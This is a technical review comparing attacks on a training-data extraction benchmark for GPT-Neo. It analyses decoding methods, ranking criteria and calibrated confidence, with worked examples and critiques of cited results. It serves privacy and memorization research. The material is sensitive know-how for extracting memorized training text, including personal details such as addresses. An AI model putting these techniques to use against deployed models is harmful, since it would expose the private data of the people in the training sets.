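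The remaining attacks on the benchmark should count as later or separate work, since neither *Ethicist* nor *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* describes itself as an entry. The prompt-tuning paper, posted in May 2023, lists greedy decoding from the 2022 memorization study as the only other known attack in this setting. The Delft paper and the *Bag of Tricks* paper had both been out for about three months by then, so the contest's results were evidently not widely known.

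## Generating candidate suffixes

An attack on the benchmark has to generate at least one candidate suffix for each prefix before it can choose a guess, and no ranking method can pick a suffix that the model never produced.

### The organizers' baseline

The organizers published a simple attack for entrants to improve on. It gives GPT-Neo a prefix and draws 50 tokens one at a time, at random, in proportion to the model's probabilities. After repeating this many times for each prefix, it keeps the candidate suffix with the lowest loss. Yu and colleagues describe a version that limits each draw to the ten most probable tokens.

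Google Research's page calls the number of candidates per prefix "num-trials". With one trial, the program finishes in minutes instead of hours. A full run writes several files of guesses, from "guess1.csv" to "guess100.csv", apparently so that entrants can see how much the extra candidates improve the results.

The baseline draws tokens at random because it would otherwise produce the same candidate every time. But randomness also introduces errors, and most of the decoding experiments were attempts to find a better compromise between variety and accuracy.

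### Eight decoding methods and one distribution

Suppose a model is given the text "The committee will meet on" and assigns five possible next tokens the probabilities in the first row of the table below. The memorized text continues with "Tuesday", which is only the second most probable. Each of the other rows shows the probability of picking each token under one method.

| Method | Monday | Tuesday | Friday | Thursday | Sunday |
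|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Greedy decoding | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k sampling, k = 2 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nucleus sampling, threshold 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Typical sampling, threshold 0.25 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.01 | <0.01 |
| Repetition penalty 1.2, "Monday" already used | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.06 |

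**Greedy decoding** always takes the most probable token. Here it picks "Monday" and gets the suffix wrong, however often the attacker runs it.

**Top-k sampling** keeps the *k* most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and draws from those tokens. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) explains that the rest are cut off because a model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability, including thousands that make no sense, and plain sampling occasionally picks one of those.

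**Nucleus sampling** keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold. "Monday" and "Tuesday" add up to only 0.70, so a threshold of 0.8 also includes "Friday". *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), which introduced the method, argues that no fixed *k* works everywhere. A small *k* discards good tokens when many are about equally likely, and a large *k* includes bad ones when a single token dominates.

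In memorized text, a single token often has most of the probability at each step. If the correct token has a probability of 0.95 at every step and the other nine in the top ten share the rest, top-k sampling with *k* = 10 produces all 50 correct tokens only 8% of the time. Nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.6 keeps only the correct token at each step, so it always produces the correct suffix.

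**Typical sampling** favors tokens whose surprise is close to the average. A token's surprise is its negative log probability, and the average is taken over all tokens, weighted by probability. In the example the average is 1.39. "Tuesday" has a surprise of 1.20 and "Monday" 0.92, so "Tuesday" comes first, and its probability alone reaches a threshold of 0.25. A threshold of 0.6 would keep both.

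**Temperature** changes how strongly sampling favors the top tokens. At temperature *T*, a token with probability $p_i$ gets the new probability

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

Temperatures below 1 favor the top tokens more, and temperatures above 1 favor them less. As *T* approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

**The repetition penalty** makes the model less likely to reuse a token. A model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. If a token has already occurred, the penalty divides its logit by a number *r*. For example, if the logit of a repeated "Monday" is 4, then *r* = 1.2 lowers it to 3.33, and the token's probability falls from 0.40 to 0.25. A value of *r* below 1 encourages repetition.

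**Beam search** keeps several partial continuations, extends all of them at each step, and retains the most probable. With a width of two, it starts with both "Monday" and "Tuesday". Suppose "morning" is the most probable next token in both cases, with a probability of 0.3 after "Monday" and 0.9 after "Tuesday". "Monday morning" then has a probability of 0.40 × 0.3 = 0.12 and "Tuesday morning" has 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27, so "Tuesday morning" becomes the more probable continuation. Hugging Face's *Text generation strategies*, the manual for a widely used software library, says the method's advantage over greedy decoding is that it can find probable sequences that start with a less probable token. The library can also return several of the final continuations, which gives an attacker several candidates from one search.

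**Contrastive search** comes from Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation*. From the *k* most probable tokens, it takes the token *v* with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,p(v\mid x_{<t})-\alpha\,\max_{1\le j\le t-1} s(h_v,h_{x_j}).$$

Here $p(v\mid x_{<t})$ is the token's probability, $h_v$ is the model's internal vector for it, and *s* is the cosine similarity between that vector and the vector of an earlier token. The method penalizes a token for resembling earlier ones. For example, suppose α = 0.6, "Monday" has a probability of 0.40 and a highest similarity of 0.95, and "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.30 and a highest similarity of 0.80. "Monday" scores 0.4 × 0.40 − 0.6 × 0.95 = −0.41 and "Tuesday" scores 0.4 × 0.30 − 0.6 × 0.80 = −0.36, so the method picks "Tuesday". With α = 0, the method is the same as greedy decoding.

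Researchers developed most of these methods to make models write better prose. When Su and colleagues had a fine-tuned GPT-2 continue Wikipedia articles using greedy decoding, about 69% of the two-token sequences in its output were repeats, compared with 4% in human text. An attacker doesn't need the text to be interesting, and training raises the probability of the training text, so, as Yu and colleagues point out, searching for the most probable continuation suits extraction well.

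### How one token can hide a memorized suffix

A model can assign very high probability to almost all of a suffix and still almost never produce it. Suppose that 49 of the 50 correct tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the other one has 0.01. The chance of sampling the whole suffix in one attempt is

$$0.99^{49}\times 0.01\approx 0.006.$$

That is about a hundredth of what the chance would be if every token had a probability of 0.99. Even with the odd token, the suffix has a perplexity of only 1.11, so an attacker who saw it among the candidates would have good reason to choose it.

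More samples help, but only up to a point. If one attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n,$$

which comes to 46% for 100 attempts here. If the odd token has a probability of 0.001, it is only 6%. And if ten other tokens are more probable at that position, the baseline can never produce the suffix, because it draws only from the top ten. Researchers have since built measures of memorization on such probabilities. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, propose one as an alternative to the usual test, which only checks whether the model's output matches the suffix.

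Sampling can also miss a suffix because small uncertainties accumulate over many tokens. If each of the 50 correct tokens has a probability of 0.9 and a single rival has the other 0.1, sampling produces the whole suffix about once in 200 attempts. Lowering the temperature to 0.3 raises the probability of each correct token to 0.9993 and that of the whole suffix to 97%. But the same change makes a suffix much harder to sample if it contains an unlikely token. A correct token with a probability of 0.01 against a single rival with 0.99 drops to about one in 4.5 million.

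Less randomness therefore recovers suffixes in which every token is the model's most likely prediction, but misses those in which even one token is less likely than an alternative. With the longer context used in selection, GPT-Neo ranked every correct token first, but with only 50 tokens of context it ranks some of them lower.

Beam search can recover a correct token that the model ranks second, but only if its probability is close to the top token's. If the correct token has a probability of 0.04 and the top token 0.95, a search of width two keeps both at first. At the next step, the top token's branch may split into continuations with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30. Both are far above 0.04, so the search drops the correct branch.

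Yu and colleagues give examples of what happens after GPT-Neo generates a wrong token. In one, the prefix comes from a Texas Instruments software licence. The model reproduces the disclaimer correctly up to a full stop, after which the real text limits the company's liability. The model instead starts a sentence about redistribution "in source and binary forms", a stock phrase from other licences, and everything from there on is wrong. In another example, a blog's copyright notice lists the terms of a Creative Commons licence, but the model leaves out the "Share Alike" clause and adds a sentence about commercial use. In both cases the model switched to a plausible alternative, and nothing then prompted it to return to the original text.

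In other cases, only a token or two is wrong, like the misplaced line break mentioned earlier. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) adapts beam search to count such near-copies. For the open model OLMo 2 32B, it classes 2.57% of tested Wikipedia sequences as extractable, compared with 1.42% when every token must match.

Longer suffixes leave more room for both kinds of error. According to *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning*, the share of suffixes that GPT-Neo completes exactly falls roughly exponentially with their length, as one would expect if each extra token were another chance to fail.

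### The Delft comparison

For their contest entry, Al-Kaswan and colleagues tested decoding methods on 100 prefixes. They measured candidate recall, the share of prefixes whose correct suffix was among the candidates. The last column gives approximate 95% intervals, calculated from the sample size.

| Decoding | Candidates per prefix | Candidate recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, k = 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.40–0.60 |
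| Contrastive search, α = 0.6, k = 4 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.19–0.37 |
| Contrastive search, α = 0.6, k = 4 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.48–0.68 |
| Contrastive search, α = 0.6, k = 4 | 100 | 0.69 | 0.60–0.78 |
| Beam search, width 10 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.58–0.76 |
| Beam search, width 25 | 25 | 0.53 | 0.43–0.63 |
| Beam search, width 50 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.47–0.67 |

The first row's settings are those of top-*k* sampling, with the same *k* as the baseline. The paper labels the row "Greedy", but greedy decoding can't give ten different candidates.

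With a hundred prefixes, most of these differences could be due to chance. For ten candidates, contrastive search scores eight points above top-k sampling and nine below beam search, but the standard error of each difference is about seven points, assuming the samples are independent. If all methods ran on the same prefixes, the comparison may be somewhat more precise, but the paper doesn't report how often two methods succeeded on the same ones. The team also tried four other settings for contrastive search with ten candidates, which scored between 0.46 and 0.52. Picking the best of five settings on such a small sample tends to overstate how well that setting works.

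One result that did hold up was the candidate recall of the team's chosen method. When the team later used it to generate 100 candidates for each of 1,000 test prefixes, recall was 0.669, with a standard error of 0.015.

Beam search with ten candidates did about as well as contrastive search with ten times as many. Al-Kaswan and colleagues nevertheless call contrastive search the best strategy and say that a beam wide enough to compete was too slow and needed too much memory. That may have been true on their hardware, but their attack took about an hour of the 24 the contest allowed, so speed alone seems a weak reason to reject beam search. The drop to 0.53 at a beam width of 25 is also odd, since that search returned more candidates, and they don't explain it.

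### Where did 100 different candidates come from?

Contrastive search as Su and colleagues published it has no random step. It scores each of the top *k* tokens and takes the highest-scoring one, so a prefix always leads to the same continuation. According to Hugging Face's manual, it returns a single output sequence, yet the Delft team reports ten and a hundred candidates per prefix.

Their paper doesn't explain this or link to code for the attack. The settings α = 0.6 and *k* = 4 are the ones in Hugging Face's guide *Generating Human-level Text with Contrastive Search in Transformers*, published in November 2022, during the contest. The team probably used Hugging Face's library, where "top_k" also controls ordinary top-k sampling. If they turned on sampling to get several outputs, the library may have drawn at random from the four most probable tokens, perhaps without applying the penalty.

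The results look more like sampling than contrastive search. A single candidate was correct for only 28% of prefixes, whereas *Controlling the Extraction of Memorized Data from Large Language Models via Prompt-Tuning* reports 45.0% for greedy decoding on the same benchmark. Random draws from the top four tokens could easily account for that gap. The team also used the number of distinct candidates for each prefix as an input to its classifier, so some candidates must have been duplicates, as happens with random draws. This isn't proof, and the penalty may have played some part, but the entry is poor evidence that contrastive search is good at extraction.

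If the candidates were random draws, the table also shows how unequal the prefixes are. With the same 28% chance for every prefix, ten draws would find the correct suffix for

$$1-0.72^{10}\approx 96\%$$

of them. The actual figure was 58%, and even a hundred draws reached only 69%. Some suffixes must come out almost every time and others almost never, so generating more candidates soon stops paying off.

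### Less randomness, more correct guesses

Yu and colleagues instead measured top-guess accuracy, the share of 1,000 prefixes for which the one chosen candidate was correct. Their baseline scored 37.0%. The contest scores in the table come from converting the paper's "recall" figures.

| Decoding | Top-guess accuracy | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 37.0% | 32.5% |
| Temperature 0.3 | 48.9% | 32.4% |
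| Temperature varied during generation | 48.0% | 32.2% |
| Beam search, width 2 | 50.6% | 32.0% |
| Beam search, width 5 | 51.3% | 32.2% |
| Settings combined by hand | 48.8% | 32.4% |
| Automatic tuning | 49.4% | 32.7% |

Making the output less random raised accuracy. Nucleus sampling did best with a threshold of about 0.6, which raised accuracy by 31%, to roughly 48.5%. In top-k sampling, accuracy fell as *k* grew. Typical sampling did best at an intermediate threshold.

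The repetition penalty was the exception. Values of *r* from 1.1 to 1.3 made almost no difference, 1.5 lowered accuracy to 34.7%, and encouraging repetition with *r* = 0.9 nearly halved accuracy, to 19.8%. Licences and copyright notices often repeat words, but at particular places, so changing the score of every repeated token disturbs predictions both where a word should recur and where it shouldn't.

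A search program tuned *k*, the nucleus and typical thresholds, the temperature and the repetition penalty together over up to 1,000 rounds. It selected *k* = 24, thresholds of 0.8 and 0.9, a temperature of 0.58 and a penalty of 1.04, though several other combinations worked equally well. These settings scored less than one point higher than those chosen by hand, and it is unclear from the paper whether the search used examples other than the test set.

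The standard error of each accuracy is about 1.6 points, so the experiments can't establish which of the better methods is best, but all of them beat the baseline by a wide margin.

The gain from beam search looks larger than it is. Yu and colleagues list 37.0% for a beam of width one, which should be the same as greedy decoding. But 37.0% is exactly their sampling baseline, and the prompt-tuning paper reports 45.0% for greedy decoding, averaged over five random test sets. The width-one row is probably a copy of the baseline. If so, half or more of the apparent gain from a second beam came from replacing random sampling with greedy decoding, and the second beam itself added perhaps five or six points.

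Widening the beam raised memory use from 8.8 GB at width one to 12.0 GB at width two and 21.5 GB at width seven, while accuracy stayed between 50.6% and 51.3% from width two onwards. Yu and colleagues recommend a beam width of no more than two. The prompt-tuning paper found gains up to a width of five and no steady improvement after that.

### Changing the model's predictions

The methods so far use the model's probabilities in different ways but don't change them. Yu and colleagues also tried to improve the probabilities, partly because models are trained on fixed-length blocks of text that often begin mid-sentence. An attacker's 50-token prefix may therefore not resemble the start of any block in the training data.

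**Several context lengths.** At each step the attack asks the model for its prediction four times, once with the full context and then without the first token, the first two and the first three. It combines the four predictions in a weighted average:

$$f(x_n)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{4}\epsilon_i\,f(x_n\mid x_{n-w_i},\dots,x_{n-1})}{\sum_{i=1}^{4}\epsilon_i},\qquad \epsilon_i=0.9^i.$$

Here $w_i$ is the number of earlier tokens in the *i*-th context, and the weights slightly favor longer contexts. Suppose the full context gives the correct token a probability of 0.45 and a rival 0.50, so greedy decoding would choose the rival. If three shorter contexts give the correct token 0.60, 0.55 and 0.65, and the rival 0.35, 0.40 and 0.30, the averages over all four contexts are about 0.56 and 0.39, and the correct token has the higher average.

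A second version combines the four contexts by voting. The most probable token in each context gets 5 points, the next gets 4, and so on down to 1, and the attack compares the tokens' totals.

**Looking ahead.** This method judges a token partly by what would follow it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the current token given the next one is

$$f(x_n\mid x_{n+1},x_{<n})=\frac{f(x_{n+1}\mid x_n,x_{<n})\,f(x_n\mid x_{<n})}{\sum_{x'_n} f(x_{n+1}\mid x'_n,x_{<n})\,f(x'_n\mid x_{<n})}.$$

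In the committee example, if "Monday" and "Tuesday" are the only candidates and the next token is "morning", "Tuesday" gets 0.27/(0.12 + 0.27), or 69%, although "Monday" had been more probable. Summing over all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary would take far too long, so the attack considers only the λ most probable ones.

**Shifted positions.** GPT-Neo adds a vector to each token that encodes its position in the input. A prefix normally occupies the first 50 positions, but the same passage probably stood somewhere else in its training block. The attack tries different starting positions, computes the perplexity of the prefix at each, and generates the suffix from the position with the lowest:

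$$c=\arg\min_{c^i}\ \mathcal{P}(p,c^i),$$

where $\mathcal{P}(p,c^i)$ is the perplexity of prefix *p* at the positions $c^i$.

| Method | Top-guess accuracy | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Single-trial baseline | 19.5% | 19.1% |
| Averaging over context lengths | 47.4% | 34.6% |
| Voting over context lengths | 46.7% | 34.4% |
| Looking ahead, λ = 10 | 33.1% | 25.2% |
| Looking ahead, λ = 30 | 36.7% | 27.0% |
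| Shifted positions | 16.4% | 6.4% |

Yu and colleagues report that averaging improved on the baseline by 143% and voting by 139%. Those figures are correct for the baseline in this table, but it is much weaker than the one they use elsewhere. The paper never defines a "trial". In the organizers' program it means one candidate per prefix, so 19.5% is probably the accuracy of one random continuation and 37.0% that of the best of five. (The labels are not consistent, as some tables marked "single trial" also give 37.0%.) Against 37.0%, the gain from averaging is

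$$\frac{47.4-37.0}{37.0}\approx 28\%.$$

The stronger baseline is arguably fairer, because averaging needs four predictions for every token and so takes nearly as much compute as generating several candidates.

The paper doesn't say whether the attack samples from the averaged probabilities or takes the most likely token. If it takes the most likely token, it should be compared with the 45.0% for greedy decoding, and the remaining gain of 2.4 points is small enough to be chance. The contest score, about two points above the baseline, is better evidence for averaging.

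Looking ahead nearly doubled the accuracy of a single random candidate but was less accurate than taking the best of five, and the computation it needs grows in proportion to λ. Beam search with a width of two uses later tokens in much the same way and did far better.

Shifting positions made exact recovery rarer, although the average number of wrong tokens in a suffix fell from 26.9 to 21.2. One reason may be that the method looks for a single position that a passage had in training. The passages almost certainly repeat in the training data, so a typical one will have appeared at several positions.

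### Why the tricks did not add up

Combinations did no better than single methods, although Yu and colleagues had expected them to. Averaging over context lengths scored 47.4% alone, 46.7% with a beam of width two, 46.5% with the automatically tuned settings, and 46.8% with the best of their ranking methods. The tuned settings and the beam of width two scored 49.4% and 50.6% separately, but 46.4% together. The researchers leave the reason open and recommend choosing combinations more deliberately.

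The most likely reason is that the methods overlap. Low temperature, a small nucleus and a narrow beam all prevent the random choice of an unlikely token, so once one is in use, adding the others changes little. In the earlier example, a temperature of 0.3 raised a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.9993, and cutting off the remaining 0.0007 hardly matters. None of the three helps much when the model assigns a much higher probability to the wording of a different licence. Averaging could help then, but only if dropping up to three tokens from the start of the context changes which wording is more probable.

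That explains why the gains didn't add up, but not why some combinations did worse than the methods they combined. The drop may be due partly to chance and partly to comparing a single candidate with the best of five. Settings that suit one method may also be wrong for another.

A more serious limit is that higher accuracy does not guarantee a higher contest score, as the two tables show. A temperature of 0.3 produced 489 correct guesses instead of 370, a gain of almost 12 points in accuracy, but only 324 of them came before the 100th error, compared with 325 for the baseline. This is probably because less random decoding also produces wrong candidates that are harder to distinguish from correct ones. A wrong candidate from random sampling often contains a few very unlikely tokens, which raise its loss and push it down the list. Low-temperature sampling and beam search produce fluent wrong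 candidates to which the model assigns high probability, so their loss can be as low as that of a correct one.

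## Ranking guesses by loss and related measures

An attacker has to rank guesses twice. The first ranking selects the best candidate for each prefix, which determines top-guess accuracy. The second orders the selected guesses across prefixes by confidence, which determines how many correct ones come before the 100th error. An attacker can use GPT-Neo's loss for both rankings, but it is much better at selecting candidates than at ordering guesses across prefixes.

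Suppose one prefix comes from a software licence and another from a publisher's list of office addresses. The model produces two candidates for each.

| Prefix | Candidate | Loss | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | disclaimer from a different licence | 0.08 | no |
| Licence | disclaimer with another wording | 0.09 | no |
| Addresses | the real address | 0.20 | yes |
| Addresses | a made-up address | 0.40 | no |

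The real address has a lower loss than the made-up one, so the attacker selects the right guess for that prefix. Both candidates for the licence are wrong, so any selection there would fail. But when the attacker orders the two selected guesses by loss, the wrong disclaimer comes before the real address. The disclaimer consists of stock phrases, which have a low loss whether or not they are the memorized continuation. An address contains names and numbers that are hard to predict, so its loss can be higher even when the model has memorized it.

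*Ethicist* attributes the problem to word frequency. Common words and phrases raise the likelihood of a suffix, so two correct suffixes can have very different losses if they follow different prefixes. Candidates for the same prefix share a context, so their losses are comparable.

### Measures that correct for predictable text

The simplest criterion is $\text{PPL}(s\mid p)$, the perplexity of the suffix *s* given the prefix *p*. Lower is better, and ranking by perplexity gives the same order as ranking by loss. Common and repetitive text tends to have low perplexity, so to filter it out, Carlini and colleagues compared GPT-2's perplexity with another measure of how predictable the text was.

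One such measure is the perplexity of a second model, *M′*:

$$\frac{\text{PPL}_{M'}(s\mid p)}{\text{PPL}_{M}(s\mid p)}.$$

A high ratio means that the target model *M* gives the text a much lower loss than the second model does, which suggests memorization. Carlini and colleagues used two smaller versions of GPT-2 because they expected smaller models to memorize a smaller amount of rare text. In the example above, suppose a second model gives the disclaimer a loss of 0.12 and the real address a loss of 2.5. The ratios are then about 1.04 and 10, and the address moves to the top of the ranking.

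This correction can penalise correct guesses in the contest. A second model may predict a common licence as well as GPT-Neo does, so a correct completion of that licence also gets a low ratio. That suited the GPT-2 study, which aimed to find rare text, but the contest gives the same credit for a licence found in thousands of files as for a private address. Google Research's rules also limited entrants to second models trained on other data.

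The zlib criterion replaces the second model with a compression program:

$$\frac{\text{length of } \text{zlib}(s)}{\text{PPL}(s\mid p)}.$$

*Ethicist* scores each suffix by dividing its compressed length by its perplexity. Repetitive text compresses well, so it gets a low score even if its perplexity is low. Carlini and colleagues divided by the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss. As the loss rises from 0.05 to 0.30, perplexity rises only from 1.05 to 1.35, so dividing by perplexity changes the score very little, and the order depends mostly on how well each suffix compresses. Dividing by the loss changes the score sixfold over the same range.

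The lowercase criterion compares the suffix with a copy in which every capital letter is replaced by a small one:

$$\frac{\text{PPL}(\text{lowercase}(s)\mid p)}{\text{PPL}(s\mid p)}.$$

A model that has memorized a passage should assign high probability to its exact capitalization, so lowercasing the passage should raise the perplexity sharply. In the GPT-2 study, this measure tended to find headlines and error logs. It doesn't help with a suffix that has no capitals, because the ratio is then always 1.

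The GPT-2 study also used the lowest perplexity over any window of 50 tokens. A contest suffix is exactly 50 tokens long, so this measure equals its ordinary perplexity.

### Rewarding confidence and ignoring outliers

Yu and colleagues found that the true suffix did not always have the lowest perplexity among the candidates. They tried two criteria that look at individual tokens. The high-confidence reward subtracts 0.1 from the perplexity for every token with a probability above 0.9:

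$$\text{score}(s)=\text{PPL}(s\mid p)-0.1\times\#\{i:\Pr(s_i\mid p,s_{<i})>0.9\}.$$

A lower score is better. The researchers also require the token to lead the others by some margin, but any token above 0.9 already leads by at least 0.8.

Suppose the true suffix has 49 tokens with probability 0.99 each and one with probability 0.001, while a wrong candidate has 50 tokens with probability 0.88 each. Their perplexities are 1.16 and 1.14, so ranking by perplexity puts the wrong candidate first. With the reward, the true suffix scores 1.16 − 4.9 = −3.74 and the wrong one stays at 1.14. Since the reward can reach 5 and the perplexity of a good candidate is close to 1, the ranking depends mostly on the number of confident tokens.

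The other criterion leaves out tokens whose log probability is more than three standard deviations from the mean, and averages the rest:

$$\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{i\in K}\log \Pr(s_i\mid p,s_{<i}),\qquad K=\{i:\ |\log \Pr(s_i\mid p,s_{<i})-\mu|<3\sigma\}.$$

Yu and colleagues compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ over a batch. They reason that people occasionally write a surprising word, so one unlikely token should not count against a suffix. In the example, dropping the token with a probability of 0.001 lowers the perplexity of the true suffix to 1.01. But an unlikely token may also be the point where a wrong candidate diverges from the memorized text, in which case this criterion discards the best evidence of the error.

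The table gives their results, with the contest scores again converted from what they call recall.

| Ranking criterion | Top-guess accuracy | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (baseline) | 37.0% | 32.5% |
| Perplexity divided by zlib length | 37.1% | 31.7% |
| Perplexity multiplied by zlib length | 37.1% | 32.2% |
| Product over tokens | 36.6% | 6.6% |
| High-confidence reward | 40.6% | 34.1% |
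| Excluding outliers | 37.1% | 30.8% |

The high-confidence reward raised accuracy by 3.6 points, and the other criteria changed it by less than half a point. These are single runs on 1,000 prefixes, so the gain is weak evidence at best that the reward helps.

The product's score of 6.6% looks like the result of a mistake in the formula or the program. Multiplying the probabilities of all 50 tokens must rank the guesses in the same order as perplexity, because every suffix has the same length. The formula in the paper multiplies the logarithms of the probabilities instead. A single token with a probability near 1 has a logarithm near 0 and can shrink the whole product, however unlikely the other tokens are.

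### Selecting a candidate: little to gain

Al Sahili and colleagues repeated the comparison with eleven criteria that require no training. They generated 20 candidates per prefix, using decoding settings that included the automatically tuned ones from Yu and colleagues, and averaged the results over five runs. To test the criteria across prefixes as well, they took the most likely candidate for each of the 1,000 prefixes and measured how well each criterion separated correct guesses from wrong ones.

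Their measure of separation, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct guess scores better than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing at random gives 50%. These are the results for the tuned settings:

| Criterion | What it uses | Top-guess accuracy | AUROC across prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | average log probability of the suffix | 50.8% | 82.6% |
| Zlib | likelihood relative to compressed length | 50.1% | 82.2% |
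| High-confidence reward | likelihood plus a bonus for confident tokens | 50.4% | 82.8% |
| Outliers replaced | likelihood, with outlying tokens set to the mean | 49.0% | 79.6% |
| Lowercase | effect of removing capitals | 43.7% | 68.7% |
| Min-K% | only the least likely 20% of tokens | 51.0% | 83.9% |
| Min-K%++ | the same, adjusted for the spread of predictions at each position | 47.3% | 55.7% |
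| SURP | only tokens that contradict a confident prediction | 49.1% | 81.7% |
| ReCaLL | effect of putting unrelated, unseen text in front | 50.8% | 68.8% |
| Con-ReCaLL | effect of unseen text compared with training text | 50.4% | 67.6% |
| S-ReCaLL | effect of removing the true prefix | 50.9% | 87.9% |

No criterion was clearly better than likelihood at selecting a candidate. The best, Min-K%, gained 0.2 points, or two prefixes in a thousand. On 15,000 prefixes, where chance matters much less, the largest gain was also 0.2 points, from S-ReCaLL.

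The high-confidence reward did not help either. With top-*k* sampling, the closest match to Yu and colleagues' baseline, it scored 46.5%, the same as ranking by likelihood. Al Sahili and colleagues scaled the reward differently, which may explain some of the difference between the two results, but an improvement that disappears under different scaling is unreliable.

Corrections for predictable text probably do so little here because the candidates for one prefix are so alike. All have 50 tokens, and they are usually on the same subject and in the same style, so their compressed lengths are similar and a second model often assigns them similar probabilities. Dividing their scores by nearly the same number barely changes their order. The same corrections helped Carlini and colleagues a great deal because they were comparing GPT-2 samples on unrelated subjects, which is much more like ranking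 across prefixes.

Al Sahili and colleagues found that the lowercase comparison reduced accuracy by about seven points, and by 19 with top-*k* sampling, but *Ethicist* reports that it did as well as perplexity. The two groups may have calculated the ratio differently.

### Ordering guesses: much more to gain

The criteria differ widely in how well they rank guesses across prefixes. ReCaLL, for example, matched likelihood at selecting candidates but was far worse at separating correct guesses from wrong ones.

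S-ReCaLL did best. It divides the loss of the suffix without its prefix by the loss with it:

$$\frac{\text{loss}(s)}{\text{loss}(s\mid p)}.$$

A stock phrase, unlike a particular address, is fairly predictable even without a prefix. If the disclaimer in the earlier example has a loss of 0.6 without its prefix and the real address has a loss of 3.0, their ratios are 7.5 and 15, so the address ranks first. The method also suits the contest because it uses only GPT-Neo.

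S-ReCaLL has a modest but useful advantage over likelihood. Of the 1,000 selected guesses, about 508 were correct and 492 were wrong. If the attacker accepts 5% of the wrong guesses, or about 25 errors, likelihood recovers 37.2% of the correct ones (roughly 189 suffixes) and S-ReCaLL recovers 40.9% (roughly 208).

Min-K% and the outlier criterion treat unlikely tokens in opposite ways. Min-K% uses only the ten least likely tokens of a suffix and did slightly better than likelihood, while removing the effect of outliers made the ranking worse. The least likely tokens apparently provide a lot of information about whether a guess is correct, so an attacker benefits from keeping them.

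Al Sahili and colleagues also tried including the prefix in the score, expecting the extra context to help. To their surprise, the AUROC of likelihood fell from 82.6% to 70.0%. The prefix is genuine training text whether the guess is right or wrong, so its loss mainly reflects how predictable that text is. Differences in predictability are also what make guesses for different prefixes hard to compare.

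Their results also support the explanation that less random decoding produces more convincing wrong candidates. Likelihood had an AUROC of 87.0% with top-*k* sampling but 82.7% at a temperature of 0.3.

### Calibrated confidence

*Ethicist* proposes calibrated confidence, another way to compare guesses for different prefixes. This method compares each candidate with the other candidates for the same prefix and counts how often the model produced each one.

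Suppose the attacker samples *K* suffixes for one prefix and gets *M* distinct candidates. Candidate *i* has loss $L_i$, so the model gives all 50 of its tokens together a probability of

$$P_i=e^{-50L_i}.$$

These probabilities depend heavily on the prefix. Dividing each by the sum for all the candidates removes any factor they have in common:

$$\frac{P_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{M}P_j}.$$

For example, if rare names make every candidate for a prefix a thousand times less likely, the shares stay the same. The two disclaimers in the earlier example have probabilities of 0.018 and 0.011, so the more likely one gets a share of 62%. The real address has a probability of only 0.000045, but the other candidate is thousands of times less likely, so the address gets a share of almost 100% and now ranks above the disclaimer.

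The final step multiplies each probability by $r_i$, the number of times the candidate came up:

$$C_i=\frac{r_i\,e^{-50L_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} r_j\,e^{-50L_j}}.$$

The attacker picks the candidate with the highest $C_i$ for each prefix and uses that value to order the list.

Here is an invented case with 100 samples and three distinct candidates:

| Candidate | Loss | Probability | Times sampled | Share by probability alone | Calibrated confidence |
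|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.00055 | 74 | 26% | 88% |
| B | 0.13 | 0.00150 | 3 | 72% | 10% |
| C | 0.20 | 0.00005 | 23 | 2% | 2% |

B is 2.7 times as likely as A, but A came up about 25 times as often, so A wins comfortably.

The model can produce a less likely candidate more often than a likelier one. This would be rare with plain sampling, but the researchers used nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.7 and a temperature of 0.8. If the correct token has a probability of 0.75, it fills the nucleus by itself and the model always picks it. A suffix with 20 such tokens and 30 that are certain has a probability of only 0.3%, yet it would come up in every sample. The count therefore favors suffixes that are fairly probable at every step over those with a lower loss but one unlikely token.

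*Ethicist* gives an example from a run with a soft prompt, where the prefix comes from an online shop's terms of sale. The correct suffix, which names the city whose courts have jurisdiction, had a loss of 0.1412, came up 74 times and had a confidence of 0.89. A wrong one, which stops at the state and then repeats itself, had a slightly lower loss of 0.1399 but came up only 8 times and had a confidence of 0.10. The least likely token in the correct suffix had a probability of about 0.45, compared with 0.1 in the wrong one.

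Across the test set, in the same set-up, correct predictions also came up more often than wrong ones, averaging 85 times in 100 compared with 30.

This method only works with random decoding, because greedy decoding and beam search run once and give no counts. A very low temperature probably makes the counts less useful, because most prefixes then produce nearly the same suffix every time, whether or not it is correct.

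### Results on GPT-Neo without a soft prompt

*Ethicist* compares five criteria on 1,000 test prefixes, using 100 samples for each:

| Ranking criterion | Top-guess accuracy | Contest score |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 51.3% | 32.2% |
| Comparison with a second model | 51.9% | 37.4% |
| Zlib | 49.7% | 25.6% |
| Lowercase | 51.5% | 32.5% |
| Calibrated confidence | 50.9% | 38.0% |

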